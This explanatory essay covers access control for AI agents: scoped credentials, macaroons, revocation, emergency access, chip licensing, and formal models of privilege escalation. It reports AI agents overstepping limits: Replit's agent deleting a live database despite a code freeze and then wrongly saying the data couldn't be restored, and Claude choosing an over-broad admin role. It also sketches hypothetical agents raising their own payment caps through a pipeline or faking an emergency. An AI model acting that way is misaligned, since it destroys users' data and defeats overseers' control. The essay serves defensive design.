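In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app on Replit, a platform whose agent writes software from plain descriptions. The agent deleted the app's live database. SaaStr counts 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles among the losses. Lemkin had told the agent to stop changing anything, and had repeated this in eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself (Fortune, 2025).

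The eleven warnings were only text in a prompt. The app used one database for both development and live use, and no limit stopped the agent's development sessions from writing to it. SaaStr admits it had never imagined that development and live use shared a database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it "should never be possible".

Replit then separated the databases. According to its documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to a development database, while the published app has its own connection to the live one. An agent that ignores a warning should damage only test data, unless it finds the login for the live database elsewhere. SaaStr points out that the separation still doesn't enforce a freeze on code changes.

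### Why the agent needs its own credential

A separate account makes an agent's actions traceable and its access easy to withdraw. The Kiro case adds another reason to have one, because an engineer's role grants access for everything she does in her job, perhaps including emergencies that come up once a year, while an agent's task needs a small part of that access for an afternoon.

The agent shouldn't gain anything by having a separate account, either. It should be able to do only what the engineer may do, the agent's own account permits and the present task requires:

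allowed = engineer's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's limits

The symbol ∩ means that an action must appear in all three sets. Suppose an engineer may restart or delete any server, her agent may restart any server, and the task concerns a test server. The agent may only restart the test server. If the engineer moves to another department and loses her permissions, the agent loses them too. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) applies the same rule to chains of agents, so that an action uses only the privileges that every participant in the chain has.

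Kim and Kim (2026), in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, built a system that gives agents their own credentials for websites. The user asks an authorisation server for a key for one agent and states how far they trust that agent. In the paper's example, keys last two hours from first use for a highly trusted agent, one hour for a moderately trusted agent and five minutes for a barely trusted one. The server releases each key to the agent only once. The user separately chooses what information on the site the agent may see, and the website enforces that choice.

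Even a narrow credential covers a class of actions, so it doesn't settle whether a particular request is acceptable. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, argue that acceptability can also depend on the target, the time and the version of the rules. They designed a proof that an agent would attach to each request, showing, without revealing private details, that the request complies with the rules. Their prototype doesn't yet tie the proof to the context, such as whether a system is for testing or live use, which was the most important detail at Replit.

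### Macaroons: tokens that only get narrower

Agents often divide a task among sub-agents, each of which should get less access than the agent that called it. If the calling agent passes on its own token, every sub-agent can do everything the calling agent can. Under OAuth, the usual standard for giving one program limited access to another, only the authorisation server can narrow a token, as *AIP* (2026) explains. An agent must therefore ask the server each time it needs a narrower token for a sub-agent.

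*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a token whose permissions any holder can narrow without contacting anyone. The token relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short value. Nobody can compute the value without the key, or recover the key from the value.

To create a macaroon, the service picks an identifier and computes the first signature from it with a secret key that only the service holds. Anyone who adds a restriction uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

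first signature = HMAC(key, identifier)

new signature = HMAC(old signature, restriction)

The token consists of the identifier, the list of restrictions and the latest signature. The earlier signatures aren't in it.

#### An example with two sub-agents

Suppose the release agent has a token for paying cloud bills. It tells a billing sub-agent to pay one supplier, and the billing sub-agent tells a history sub-agent to look up old payments to that supplier. K is the payment service's secret key.

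s0 = HMAC(K, "token 7041")

s1 = HMAC(s0, "at most $20,000 per payment")

s2 = HMAC(s1, "supplier A only, until 12:00")

s3 = HMAC(s2, "read only")

The payment service computes s0 and s1 and gives the release agent the token with s1. The release agent computes s2 for the billing sub-agent, which computes s3 for the history sub-agent.

| Holder | Signature in its token | What the payment service accepts |
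|---|---|---|
| Release agent | s1 | Reading payment records, and payments of up to $20,000 each |
| Billing sub-agent | s2 | The same, for supplier A only, until 12:00 |
| History sub-agent | s3 | Reading supplier A's payment records until 12:00 |

When a request arrives, the service recomputes the chain from K, using the restrictions listed in the token, and compares the result with the signature. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

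Suppose the history sub-agent reads an old invoice containing a planted instruction to pay supplier A $15,000, and tries to comply.

- It sends the payment request with its token unchanged. The signature is valid, but the request breaks the "read only" restriction, so the service refuses.
- It deletes "read only" from the list. The service recomputes the chain and gets s2, which doesn't match the s3 in the token. The sub-agent would need s2 to pass, and it can't calculate s2 from s3.
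- It adds a new line, "payments allowed". It can compute a valid signature for this, but "read only" is still in the list and the service requires every line to hold.

Expiry times work the same way. If several restrictions set one, the earliest wins, as Madden (2024) notes.

In Birgisson and colleagues' design, a restriction on a macaroon can also require fresh proof from another named service before a request succeeds. For example, the payment service could add a restriction that any payment above $5,000 needs proof from the managers' approval service, and no sub-agent further down the chain could remove it.

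#### What the signatures don't guarantee

The cryptography prevents an agent from widening a token's permissions, but doesn't require it to narrow them before passing the token on. If the release agent gives a sub-agent its own token unchanged because that is quicker, every signature remains valid. A sub-agent can also use a broader token that it finds in shared memory or a log file, because the service accepts a macaroon from whoever presents it unless a restriction ties the macaroon to a particular machine or user.

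Each copy of a token carries the token's full limits. If the release agent gives ten sub-agents a token for payments of up to $2,000 each, every sub-agent can make any number of $2,000 payments. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes writing spending budgets into tokens and having services check that each grant is narrower than the last. But a budget limits total spending only if some service tracks spending across all the copies.

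A service needs the key to check a macaroon, and with that key it can also create new ones. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that needing the key for checking is a clear disadvantage compared with public-key signatures. *AIP* therefore recommends macaroons for simple cases within one organisation, where every service that checks them is trusted. That covers a company that controls both the agent and the payment service, but not one whose agent spends money at hundreds of shops.

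Macaroons have also been slow to catch on. In *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, the hosting company Fly.io shows that their verification code fits in about ten lines, but describes them as more talked about than implemented. Madden adds that they have no common standard.

#### Choosing the first limits

In CAPMAS, Veski and colleagues try to limit the token's permissions from the start. The user writes a request, such as a question about the salary of a project's leader. Before any agent runs, a small model compares the request with descriptions of all available permissions and selects the few closest matches. The server writes these into the token, a macaroon, which agents can only restrict further.

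On systems with more than 3,100 possible operations, the model selected exactly the right permissions for just over 90% of requests, in about 17 milliseconds. CAPMAS gave agents 99.5% fewer unnecessary permissions than passing on all of the user's permissions. Narrowing a token locally was 30 times faster than getting a new one from an OAuth server.

These results are useful, but a model chose the starting permissions and got them wrong for almost one request in ten. If a permission is missing, the task fails and somebody will probably want to add more. CAPMAS also assumes that the agents' code is trustworthy, even if the model's reasoning is unreliable. The release agent's job is repetitive enough that a person can write the first limits once and the company can reuse them every day.

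### Recording authority and enforcing it

Macaroons show which restrictions apply, but not which person originally authorised the task or which agent added each restriction. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP* (Human Delegation Provenance), proposes a token that records both. It identifies the person and the session in which it is valid, and includes a plain-language description of what the person authorised. Each agent that passes on the work adds an entry describing what it intends to do. Every new signature covers all the earlier entries, so nobody without the signing key can alter, remove or insert one unnoticed.

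Anyone with the issuer's public key can check the token without a network connection. The check rejects a token that has expired, belongs to another session or has passed through too many agents. But it doesn't test whether an action fits what the person authorised. Dalugoda states that HDP provides "the record, not the enforcement". If a person authorises a report on cloud spending and an agent pays a bill instead, the token can still pass every check. An agent can also describe its action falsely in its own entry, and the signature will preserve that description.

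Another weakness of the first version is that every entry is signed with the issuer's key, so a signature proves that the issuer recorded the entry but not which agent made it. If an operator gave agents that key so that they could add entries themselves, any of them could also forge the person's authorisation. The operator should therefore keep the key in a separate signing service. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in the next version.

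ChainIT's Provable Authority protocol, by Blackburn and colleagues, focuses on enforcement. It keeps a permanent record of what a principal delegated to an agent, but the record isn't a credential, so the agent can't spend money with it. For each payment, a control system checks the agent's current authority and reserves the money against the agent's total limit. It then issues a single-use credential for that payment, which expires after seconds or minutes.

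The reservation prevents simultaneous requests from exceeding the spending limit, which simpler systems allow. In the paper's example, an agent can spend up to $25,000 a month and has $5,000 left when two requests for $4,000 arrive together. If the system checked both against the balance before subtracting either, both would pass and the agent would overspend by $3,000. With reservations, the system sets aside $4,000 for the first request and rejects the second because only $1,000 remains.

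| Design | What it limits | Running total | What its paper reports testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroons | Each request, through the restrictions in the token | None, unless the service adds a count | A prototype's performance |
| CAPMAS | Each request, starting from permissions that a model selected | None in the token itself | Speed, network use and the accuracy of the selected permissions |
| HDP | Expiry, session and number of handovers | None | No experiment; it states expected speeds, such as under 2 milliseconds to check ten handovers |
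| Provable Authority | One exact payment, under a total limit | Kept by the control system | No test results |

ChainIT sells identity services, so an operator should treat its paper as a specification to test, not as evidence that the system works. The system's parts are sensible, and a company could build the reservation step for its own payment service without buying anything. HDP would add an audit record to such a system, but it would not have stopped the deletions by Kiro or Replit's agent unless a separate program had enforced the scope it recorded.

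### How much an agent can do after withdrawal

Suppose an operator revokes a credential, but the services that accept it don't hear about this and go on accepting it until it expires. The most the agent can do in that time is:

actions after revocation = actions per minute × minutes of validity remaining

At 10 actions a minute, a 60-minute credential that the operator revokes immediately after issue still allows up to 600 actions before it expires, and a 5-minute credential allows up to 50. At $100 an action, that is up to $60,000 or $5,000. If the operator revokes the credential at a random moment, the averages are half these amounts, because the credential is on average halfway through its life.

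If a total cap leaves the agent $8,000 to spend this month, the company can lose at most $8,000 with the longer credential and still up to $5,000 with the shorter one. For an agent that spends money, a low cap may therefore limit losses more than a short expiry does. No similar cap exists for a bad software update, because one update can affect every customer.

The formula also assumes a fixed rate. An attacker who controls the agent will probably act as fast as the payment service allows. At 100 actions a minute, the attacker could take up to 500 actions before the 5-minute credential expires. The service should enforce a maximum rate a little above what the agent normally needs.

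#### Time before the decision

Short-lived credentials limit an agent only after the operator decides to stop it, because until then the agent keeps getting new ones. In the OpenAI incident of September 2026, about two and a half hours passed between the alarm and the end of the training run. An agent taking 10 actions a minute would take 1,500 in that time. If its credential then stayed valid for another 60 minutes, it could take up to 600 more, for a total of 2,100. With a 5-minute credential, it could take up to 50 more, for a total of 1,550. Cutting the validity from 60 minutes to 5 would therefore reduce the total by only about a quarter. An operator in that position would gain more by having the alarm suspend the credential automatically and a person decide whether to restore it.

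Short-lived credentials also need frequent renewal. A 5-minute credential needs 288 renewals a day, too many for a person to consider carefully. The company can use two levels, as with root and online keys. Each morning a manager signs a 24-hour grant. While the grant is in force, an automated issuer outside the agent's control keeps giving the agent new 5-minute credentials. If someone suspends the grant, the agent's access ends within five minutes, and if nobody signs a new one, access ends the next morning.

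Single-use credentials make the calculation easier. If an issuer checks the agent's status before each payment, then after revocation the agent can make only the payments that already have credentials. Under the Provable Authority design, that might be one or two payments, but the issuer has to answer for every action the agent takes.

### Revocation lists and online checks

The operator can revoke a credential before it expires by publishing a signed list of revoked credentials, which each service downloads at intervals, or by running a status service that each service queries for every request. The table assumes 10 actions a minute and an operator that revokes at the worst moment.

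| Method | Most actions after revocation | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute credential, expiry only | 600 | The service's clock |
| 5-minute credential, expiry only | 50 | The issuer, every five minutes |
| 60-minute credential, with a revocation list at most 15 minutes old | 150 | The list's publisher and the download |
| 60-minute credential, with an online check of every request | Only requests that have already passed the check | The status service, at every request |

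Checking a credential's status online is the quickest way to make a withdrawal take effect, but it delays each request and adds another system that can fail. If every agent in the company depends on a status service that works 99.9% of the time, they all stop whenever it is down, which is about 43 minutes in a 30-day month.

HDP deliberately has no revocation list, and its tokens last 24 hours by default. An agent taking 10 actions a minute could take 14,400 in that time, unless the session ends first. Dalugoda advises lifetimes of minutes where security matters more, and operators should probably make that the default for agents that can spend money or change live systems.

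Birgisson and colleagues show how to combine these methods. A macaroon can last for weeks but require a recent proof from a revocation service, and the company can decide how old that proof may be. For example, the company might accept a proof from the last hour for reading records but require one from the last ten seconds for a payment. The agent then carries one long-lived token, and withdrawing it stops new payments within ten seconds.

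### When the check fails

Sooner or later, a service will be unable to check whether a credential is still valid. It can then refuse the request (failing closed) or allow it (failing open).

Failing open keeps the work going, but an attacker who has stolen a credential and can block the path to the status service can keep using the credential after it has been revoked. Web browsers have had this problem with certificates, because many accept a certificate when the revocation server doesn't answer. Failing closed prevents this but lets anyone who can disrupt the status service stop the company's agents.

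The choice can depend on the action. Blackburn and colleagues let a service use a saved answer while it is recent enough:

current time − time of saved answer ≤ the smaller of two limits

One limit depends on the payment's risk, and the other comes from the company's rules. A small, reversible payment to a known supplier can go ahead on a saved answer. A payment that is irreversible or goes to a new supplier needs a live answer. If the service can't get one, it holds or refuses the payment.

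When the check is down, the release agent could keep running tests for about an hour on a saved answer. Publishing an update should fail closed, and so should most payments, since a cloud supplier will usually accept payment a day late. Withdrawing a faulty update is harder to classify. The company wants that to work during an outage, but an attacker could use the same power to withdraw a security fix. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent suspend new downloads of an update for an hour during an outage, and require a person to make the withdrawal permanent.

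When a payment request gets no reply, Blackburn and colleagues require the system to find out whether the payment went through before it tries again.

### Emergency access

A company that blocks actions when its approval system fails still needs a way to release an urgent security fix. The usual solution is an emergency account with broad permissions that let its users skip some of the normal checks. This is often called break-glass access, after the glass over a fire alarm.

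Such accounts are easy to overuse. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied the access logs of a hospital records system in 2006. Staff could override the normal limits on whose records they could open if they gave a reason. They did so too often, and in too many parts of the hospital, for the overrides to count as exceptions. The log was so large, and the reasons so vague, that nobody could feasibly check it for misuse. Most overrides may well have been for good medical reasons, which suggests that the ordinary rules didn't match the work.

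An agent adds a way to abuse emergency access, because an attacker who controls it may be able to create the emergency. The agent could flood the approval service with requests until the service fails, then report that customers are exposed to a serious flaw and that only the emergency account can help. A tired engineer might then use the account to publish the file the agent has prepared.

These rules would limit the danger without making the account useless:

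- Only people can open the account, with keys that the agent can't use, and it takes two of them.
- It expires after an hour or two, and renewing it takes the same two people.
- It covers a short list of actions, such as publishing the last known good version or a fix that engineers have reviewed.
- Opening it alerts people who aren't involved in the emergency, through a channel that the agent doesn't control.
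- Someone reviews every use within a few days and asks whether the normal rules should change.

The agent's own credentials should stay unchanged throughout. If engineers need its help to diagnose the fault, they can give it read-only access for that purpose.

The company should rehearse this twice a year or so, because an emergency key that nobody has tried may belong to someone who has left. It should also count real uses of the account. One a year is probably healthy, but one a week would mean the account has become an ordinary way to publish, with fewer checks than the official one.

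An engineer whose role always includes the right to delete live systems has a kind of emergency access without having to request it. Removing such rights from everyday roles and requiring two people to use them would protect against mistakes by both the engineer and any agent that borrows the role.

### Chips that stop without a licence

Some AI policy researchers have proposed that the chips running AI systems should work only with a current licence, one that expires and is signed by a regulator or another authority. Most of these proposals aim to stop smuggling or the secret training of dangerous models, but they would also give people outside a company a way to halt its AI systems.

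James Petrie described a near-term version in 2024, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing*. The licence check would run in the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. In outline, such a scheme works like this:

1. The chip stores the authority's public key and has an identity of its own.
2. The owner applies for a licence, and the authority signs one that names the chip and how much computing it may do.
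3. The firmware verifies the signature and counts the computing as the chip works.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new licence.

The chip doesn't need an internet connection, so its owner can't evade the limit by taking it offline. As with any other credential, if the authority refuses to renew the licence, the chip can still use its remaining allowance. For a licence that covers a month's computing, that could be up to a month's computing.

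Petrie thought that a firmware update could let existing chips support this within about a year, if they had certain common security features, and that Nvidia's H100 appeared to have them. He acknowledged that someone with physical access might defeat the check, though doing so reliably on thousands of chips could be difficult and expensive.

The industry's response has been hostile. In August 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said publicly that its chips had no kill switches and shouldn't have any, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. China's internet regulator had summoned the company days earlier over suspected back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require exported chips to verify their location, which is a much weaker measure than requiring chips to have a licence to run.

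Nvidia has a commercial interest in rejecting controls on its products, but the security objection is serious. An attacker could steal the signing key and license any chip, or block renewals and shut down data centres that hospitals and banks rely on. An authority could divide the key among several people and let licences overlap, as the DNS root's operators do with their signatures. A government could still withhold licences for political reasons, and foreign customers might buy other chips to avoid that risk.

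A licence is also a very crude limit on an agent. It limits how much computing a chip does, regardless of whether a release agent is building a good update or a harmful one. The company still needs narrow credentials for the agent's daily work. A licence might help if someone had lost control of a large AI system and its credentials no longer constrained it, but only if the system was running on licensed chips with little allowance left.

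## Preventing an automated component from changing its own permissions

One of the four conditions for final human authority is that the agent can't change the rules the enforcement point applies. To meet it, the operator must ensure that neither the agent nor anything it can direct has write access to those rules.

"Anything it can direct" is the difficult part. It includes sub-agents, scheduled scripts and any program that acts on files the agent writes.

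### A path through the pipeline

The release agent commits small changes, such as new version numbers, to the company's source code repository. Whenever the repository changes, a program called the pipeline runs the build script stored there and copies the results to the company's servers. An engineer put the payment service's rules, including the $20,000 cap, in the same repository, so the pipeline copies those too.

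The agent can raise the payment cap from $20,000 to $200,000 by editing the repository, and the pipeline will deploy the change within minutes. A list of accounts with write access to the payment rules would not reveal this, because it would include the finance manager and the pipeline but not the agent. The agent might raise the cap because of a planted instruction, or because a $24,600 bill keeps failing and the cap appears to be the cause.

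Drawing the system as a graph makes this path visible. An arrow from A to B means that A can change B or decide what B does.

release agent → repository → pipeline → payment rules → payment service

| Arrow | Why it exists |
|---|---|
| Release agent → repository | The agent commits version numbers |
| Repository → pipeline | The pipeline runs the build script it finds there |
| Pipeline → download server | The pipeline publishes test versions |
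| Pipeline → payment rules | The pipeline copies the rules file |
| Payment rules → payment service | The service applies whatever the file contains |
| Finance manager → payment rules | The manager sets the cap |

The operator then lists the protected items: the rules, the enforcement point's program and the list of approvers' keys. The reachability check has four steps.

1. Mark the agent.
2. Mark every item that an arrow from a marked item leads to.
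3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.
4. If any protected item has a mark, the system fails.

In symbols, the system passes if:

reach(agent) ∩ protected = ∅

Here the first pass marks the repository, the second marks the pipeline, and the third marks the download server and the payment rules, so the system fails the check. The check needs to follow each arrow only once, so a program can process thousands of arrows in well under a second.

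Moving the rules file to another repository wouldn't fix this by itself. If the pipeline keeps its login for the payment service, the agent can edit the build script to use that login. The company has to remove the login too, and give it to a separate pipeline that reads only from a repository the agent can't change.

The check can miss a path if somebody leaves out an arrow, so the company should rerun it whenever it adds an account, tool or pipeline. The search should stop at a person's signed decision. The agent can send messages to the finance manager, and if that influence counted as an arrow, every system would fail the check. Stopping there means the check relies on the approver's judgement.

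### Why no program can check every rule system

The reachability check uses a fixed set of arrows, but many systems have commands that add arrows, such as those for creating an account or sharing a file. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether a program could predict the effects of such commands.

They represent a system as a table called an access matrix. Each row stands for a subject, such as a user or a running program, and each column for an object, such as a file. Subjects have columns too. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A command tests whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it carries out a fixed series of steps, each of which adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example:

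share(owner, friend, file): if cell (owner, file) contains "own", add "read" to cell (friend, file)

A command leaks a right if it adds the right to a cell that didn't contain it. A starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands, however long, can lead to a leak. Leaks aren't necessarily bad, since people need to share files. Harrison and colleagues therefore advise deleting trusted subjects from the table before checking whether it is safe. The reachability check stops at the finance manager for much the same reason.

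They proved that no program can answer this question correctly for every system. Their proof uses the Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. It has a tape of cells that each hold a symbol, a head that reads one cell at a time, and an internal state. At each move, the machine replaces the symbol under the head, changes state, and moves the head one cell left or right. Mathematicians already knew that no program can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

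An access matrix can simulate any of these machines. The table below represents a tape containing W X Y Z, with the head on the second cell and the machine in state q.

| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | W | own | | |
| s2 | | X, q | own | |
| s3 | | | Y | own |
| s4 | | | | Z, end |

Each subject stands for one cell of the tape and owns the next subject, which keeps them in order. The symbols and the state are rights that subjects have over themselves. Suppose the machine, in state q and reading X, must write Y, change to state p and move left. The matching command tests that one subject, s1, owns another, s2, and that s2 has q and X over itself. It then deletes q and X from s2, gives s2 Y, and gives s1 p. If s1 already had the symbol W, it now has W and p, and s2 has Y, just as on the tape. If the head moves past the end, another command creates a new subject.

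The right that stands for the final state therefore leaks only if the machine reaches that state. A program that could always decide safety could also decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no program can do.

This rules out a general method, but not a proof about one system. Harrison and colleagues compare the situation to programming languages, where no program can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but designers routinely prove that their own language's grammar isn't. They therefore recommend studying individual systems or restricted classes of them. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* summarises later findings on which restrictions help.

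| Restriction on the rule system | Can a program always decide whether a right can leak? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Each command carries out only one step | Yes |
| Commands delete nothing, and each tests at most two rights | No |
| Commands delete nothing, and each tests only one right | Yes |
| Commands create no subjects or objects | Yes, but perhaps far too slowly |
| A new subject never has more rights than its creator, and types of subject can't create each other in a circle | Yes, if the commands also use a few fixed steps |

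The first restriction is too severe for practical use, because a single command couldn't both create a file and make someone its owner. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* also reports an error in the 1976 analysis of how hard the question is to answer in this case.

If nothing new can be created, the number of possible tables is finite but can still be enormous. With 20 subjects, 100 objects and 5 rights, the table has 10,000 entries. Each can be present or absent, so there are 2^10,000 combinations. Harrison and colleagues showed that this version of the problem belongs to a class that no known method solves quickly in every case.

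### The take-grant model

In the same year, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in which a program can answer the question quickly. Their model, take-grant, fixes the commands in advance. It represents a system as a graph of subjects, which can act, and objects, which can't, with a list of rights on each arrow. The model has four rules.

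- Take: if x has the "take" right over y, x can copy any right that y has over z.
- Grant: if x has the "grant" right over y, x can give y any right that x has over z.
- Create: x can create something new and have any rights over it.
- Remove: x can give up its own rights.

Rights can move in an unexpected direction under these rules. Suppose a backup program can take rights from the release agent and can also write the payment rules. The arrow runs from the backup program to the agent, so the agent seems to gain nothing. But if both take part, the agent can get write access in four steps:

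1. The agent creates a folder, with take and grant rights over it. (In this model a folder can hold rights, much as a real one can hold a password file.)
2. The backup program takes the agent's grant right over the folder.
3. The backup program grants the folder its own right to write the payment rules.
4. The agent takes that right from the folder.

A backup program wouldn't normally do this, but it might if the agent can supply its instructions.

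Since direction doesn't matter between cooperating subjects, the model groups them into islands. An island is a largest possible set of subjects connected by take or grant arrows in either direction, and any right one member has, the others can get. A bridge is a path between subjects in two islands, possibly through objects, whose arrows follow one of a few patterns, such as a chain of take arrows. Subject or object x can obtain a right over y if x already has it, or if four conditions all hold:

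1. Some s has the right over y.
2. Some subject x′ either is x or can pass rights to it, through a chain of take arrows ending in a grant arrow.
3. Some subject s′ either is s or can take rights from it, through a chain of take arrows.
4. A series of islands, each connected to the next by a bridge, leads from x′ to s′.

A program can test this in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though subjects may create any number of new items. A similar test covers theft, where x gets the right without any original holder granting it. An operator usually cares more about theft, because the finance manager can always choose to give the agent more rights.

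Neither test would detect the path through the pipeline, because the agent never gets the right to write the payment rules. It puts text in the repository, and the pipeline copies that text into the payment rules. Bishop handles such cases with a second set of rules, which covers the flow of information. Under "post", a subject that reads a file can receive whatever another subject writes there, so the agent's text can reach the pipeline. Under "pass", a subject that reads from one place and writes to another can carry information between them, so the text can reach the payment rules. The arrows in the reachability check cover both transfers of rights and flows of information, so an operator should draw arrows for both.

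The take-grant model is cruder than most real systems. A subject with a grant right can pass on anything it holds, so the model can't represent someone who may share read access but not write access. It therefore predicts some leaks that the real system would prevent. The thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* extended the model, used it to find weaknesses in an existing computer system, and worked out fixes.

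For an agent's operator, these results are a strong argument for a simple rule system. It should have a few fixed commands, and nobody should be able to grant a right they lack. The agent shouldn't be able to create accounts that can write rules. A person can check such a system with a diagram, and a program can check it too. Every complicated exception, such as a rule that grants access when two other rules both apply, moves the system towards the kind that nobody can check in general. Even a successful check covers only the model, and as Bishop points out, a system is secure only if its software also implements the model correctly.

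### Kubernetes' rule against granting more than you have

Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across a cluster of computers, stores permissions in roles and uses bindings to give those roles to users or programs. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, a user can create or change a role, or a binding to it, only if they already hold every permission in the role across at least the same part of the cluster. If the release agent manages roles but can't read the cluster's stored passwords, it can't create a role that allows reading them and assign that role to itself or a sub-agent.

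The rule has deliberate exceptions. A user with the "escalate" permission can put any right into a role, and a user with "bind" can assign a role whose rights they lack. Somebody also has to set up the first roles, so Kubernetes gives members of the system:masters group unrestricted access. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that members bypass every permission check, and that removing bindings doesn't take this access away. An agent should not have either permission or belong to this group.

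The same guide lists ordinary-looking permissions that also let their holder gain rights indirectly.

| Permission | What else it allows |
|---|---|
| Start a program | Running it under any service account in the same area of the cluster, with that account's rights |
| Request tokens for service accounts | Acting as those accounts |
| Impersonate users | Using those users' rights |
| Approve certain certificate requests | Creating a login under almost any name, including that of a system component |
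| Control admission webhooks, the outside programs that inspect changes | Reading every new item, and sometimes altering it |
| Change an area's labels | Choosing a looser security policy for it |

The first row matters most for agents, because starting programs is a very common job. Suppose the enforcement point runs in the same area of the cluster as the release agent, under an account that can edit the payment rules. If the agent is allowed to start programs in that area, it can run one under that account and edit the rules. The rule against granting extra rights doesn't apply, because the agent hasn't created a role. Kubernetes guidance is to treat the boundaries within one area as weak, so the operator should put the enforcement point in another area, or preferably another cluster.

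### AWS permissions boundaries

AWS lets an administrator attach two lists to an account. The policy grants permissions, and the permissions boundary sets the most that any policy can grant. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the basic rule:

effective permissions = policy ∩ boundary

The boundary grants nothing itself. If it covers only storage and servers, adding a right to create users to the policy has no effect.

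In AWS's worked example, an administrator named María wants Zhang to create accounts without being able to exceed his limits. She gives Zhang a permissions boundary that lets him create a user only if the new user carries a boundary she has written. When Zhang forgets to attach it, AWS refuses the request. His own boundary also prevents him from removing anyone's boundary, editing the documents that define boundaries, or switching back to an older version of those documents, which might have been looser.

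An operator could do the same for a release agent that creates accounts for sub-agents, but should know about three gaps.

The owner of a stored item can attach a policy to it that gives a named user in the same AWS account access, even when the user's boundary doesn't mention that kind of item. In the example, a new user called Nikhil can't open the log store, because his boundary explicitly denies it. He can read a stored secret if the secret's own policy permits him, because his boundary neither allows nor denies that. The operator should explicitly deny access to anything the agent must never touch.

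Zhang can't use AWS's storage service, but he can create a user account that can. AWS acknowledges that María is in effect trusting him with access to storage. Kubernetes would normally refuse a request like this, because Zhang would be granting rights he doesn't have.

Zhang's boundary lets him reset passwords and create access keys for every user except María. If the company had a second administrator with no boundary, Zhang could create a key for that account and use it to remove his own limits. AWS doesn't discuss this case, but the reachability check would find it as a path from Zhang to the other administrator to the boundary. The company therefore has to add each new administrator to the list of exceptions, alongside María.

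### Rules signed with a separate key

Access controls prevent unauthorised edits only if the administrator has closed every route to the file. Signed rules protect against edits by any route, because the enforcement point checks the rules themselves. A person signs each version with a key kept offline, like the root keys described earlier, and the enforcement point has only the public key:

accept rules if Verify(public key, H(rules), signature) = true and version ≥ current version

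The agent can still overwrite the file, but the enforcement point will reject the changed file and keep the last good one. The version test stops the agent from restoring an old signed file with a higher cap.

Several products already support signed permission rules. Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose program for making permission decisions, lets developers sign a bundle of rules with a private key and verify it with a public one. SUSE's *Secure supply chain* explains how to make a Kubernetes add-on run only policies that trusted parties have signed.

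Microsoft uses signatures to protect the Windows rules about which programs may run. According to Microsoft's *Use signed policies to protect App Control for Business against tampering*, the signatures are meant to detect changes even by malware with administrator rights. If Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine, is on, the computer responds to such a change by failing to start or showing a blue screen. Microsoft's *Remove App Control for Business policies* explains that before removing a signed policy, an administrator must deploy a signed replacement with the same identity and an equal or higher version. This protects the rules, but an agent with administrator rights could still disable the machine by tampering with them.

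Signing doesn't protect policies if an automated system holds the key. SUSE's instructions explain how to sign policies with GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, which is convenient for a company whose developers already use GitHub. But if the release agent can edit the signing workflow, or edit files that the workflow signs without review, the agent can get its own rules signed.

An agent may also be able to change what a signed rule permits by changing the data the rule depends on. For example, a rule might allow payments to "any supplier on the approved list", while the list sits in a database that the agent updates when it registers invoices. The agent could then add a supplier without changing the rule. The list should also be signed, or at least protected. The stored public key should be too, because an agent that replaces it can sign its own rules.

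### Keys that only the expected software can use

An intruder might leave the rules alone and replace the enforcement point with a program that ignores them. Measured software is a defence against this. As the computer starts, each program computes the hash of the next one before running it, and a security chip such as a TPM combines the hashes:

new measurement = H(old measurement, H(next program))

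The owner can set the chip to release a key only when the measurement matches an expected value. If someone alters the enforcement point, the measurement changes and the chip withholds the key. The altered program may still run, but it can't sign updates or authorise payments with that key.

Measuring software at startup works well for an enforcement point, within limits. The measurement must cover the libraries and settings as well as the main program. Because it is taken at startup, it may not reveal an attack on the running program. Every legitimate update also changes the measurement, so somebody has to approve the new value. If the pipeline can approve it, an automated component may again be able to change its own permissions through the pipeline.

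It doesn't do the same for an AI agent. The operator can measure the agent's program and the model's weights, but the agent's actions also depend on the text it reads:

measurement = H(program, weights)

action = f(program, weights, input)

An agent that pays a genuine invoice has the same measurement as one that follows an instruction planted in a false invoice, because the code and weights are the same and only the input differs. A matching measurement shows that nobody has swapped the model for another, but the model may still attempt something it shouldn't.

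An enforcement point, like any ordinary program, responds to its input, but it accepts only a few kinds of request in a fixed format, so an engineer can work out what it will do with each. Nobody can work out what a large language model will do with every email it might receive. An operator should therefore release the signing key to a measured enforcement point and never directly to a measured agent.

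### Agents that reached for more access

Developers have published a few accounts of agents trying to widen access, most with little detail. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. Auto mode's classifier blocked the action because the role didn't match the request.

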